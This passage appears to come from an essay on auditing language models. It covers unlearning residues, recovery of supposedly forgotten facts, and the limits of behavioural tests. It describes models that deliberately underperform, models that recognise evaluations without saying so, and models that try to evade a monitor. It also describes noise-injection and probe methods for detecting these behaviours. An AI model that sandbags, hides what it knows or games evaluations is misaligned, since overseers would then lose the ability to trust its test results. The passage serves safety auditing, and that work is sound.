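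Other measures of what remains can give different results. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) estimates how many bits of information about the forgotten data remain in a model's representations. It found substantial residues after gradient-based unlearning, such as 0.41 bits in a Llama model, but much smaller ones after the methods NPO and RMU, which it describes as closer to irreversible removal. In Shone and Dunlap's study, however, NPO was among the methods that suppressed answers near the output. The studies used different data, so they could both be right. But a low estimate is itself a null result and depends on what the estimator can detect.

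The same goes for failed attempts to recover unlearned knowledge. The post *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports a test of whether unlearning works through a model's refusal mechanism. The test recovered no knowledge from the one model on which it could run properly. The post also says that Arditi and Chughtai had recovered knowledge from a different model by ablating a direction related to the forgotten subject. An auditor who tries only one recovery method could easily conclude, wrongly, that the knowledge is gone.

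### Behavioural tests

Testing a model's answers, like searching its activations, can miss information the model still has. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard tests had suggested the models had forgotten the information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts brought it out.

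Mahran argues that better questions can't always reveal what a model can distinguish, because a model that makes every distinction its evaluator makes can in principle answer exactly as a weaker model would. No test based on answers could then separate the two. Passing a test therefore shows that a model can make at least the distinctions the test requires, but failing shows that it can't only if the model was trying to pass. A safety case that uses only behaviour to argue that a model lacks an ability has to assume that the model was trying. This assumption is harder to defend for models that recognise tests without mentioning it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in Claude.

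The theorem shows that a perfect imitation exists, not that a real model could work it out. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the monitor still caught most of the attempts by models that had information about it. Changing the model can also expose an imitation that questioning would not reveal. Mahran cites Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. Honest models got steadily worse as the noise increased, but in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, models instructed to underperform got better at some noise levels. The noise probably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the ability.

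Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, apply a similar argument to regulation. They call an assurance *fragile* if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong type for the claim, though the claim may still be true. They think behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or put bounds on bias and robustness, but can't show that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. For those claims they want evidence from inside the model, although they don't think interpretability is mature enough to provide all of it.

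Their division is useful but slightly oversimplified. A bound on bias is also a claim that something is absent outside the tested examples. It is easier to defend because the tests can resemble ordinary use and the model usually has no incentive to hide its bias. Internal evidence also needs a measured detection rate, as behavioural evidence does. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that detected 95–99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. Those rates would support a claim about similar scenarios, but not about a form of deception the researchers never included.

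### Claims an auditor can defend

An auditor who finds nothing can still report something useful by replacing "the model has no concept of deception" with claims that match the evidence. These might include:

- "These 40 features did not fire on 10,000 conversations sampled from last month's use. On planted lies of the same kind, at least one of them fired 95% of the time."
- "Ablating all 40 features together changed the rate of false statements by less than one percentage point on these 500 prompts."
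- "The same search found 60 of 60 hidden objectives that another team had planted by finetuning."

Someone else can check each of these claims if the auditor also names the exact model version, dictionary, layer and search terms. The ablation claim should come with a margin of error, since a small effect can go unnoticed in 500 prompts.

A claim about change is often easier to support than one about absence. Seth and Sankarapu recommend comparing models before and after training, and Shone and Dunlap's auditor benefited from such comparisons. For instance, an auditor could report that finetuning produced no detectable change in how a model represents its users' trust, and use planted changes to measure how large a change must be for the method to detect it. This would not rule out a problem that the original model already had.
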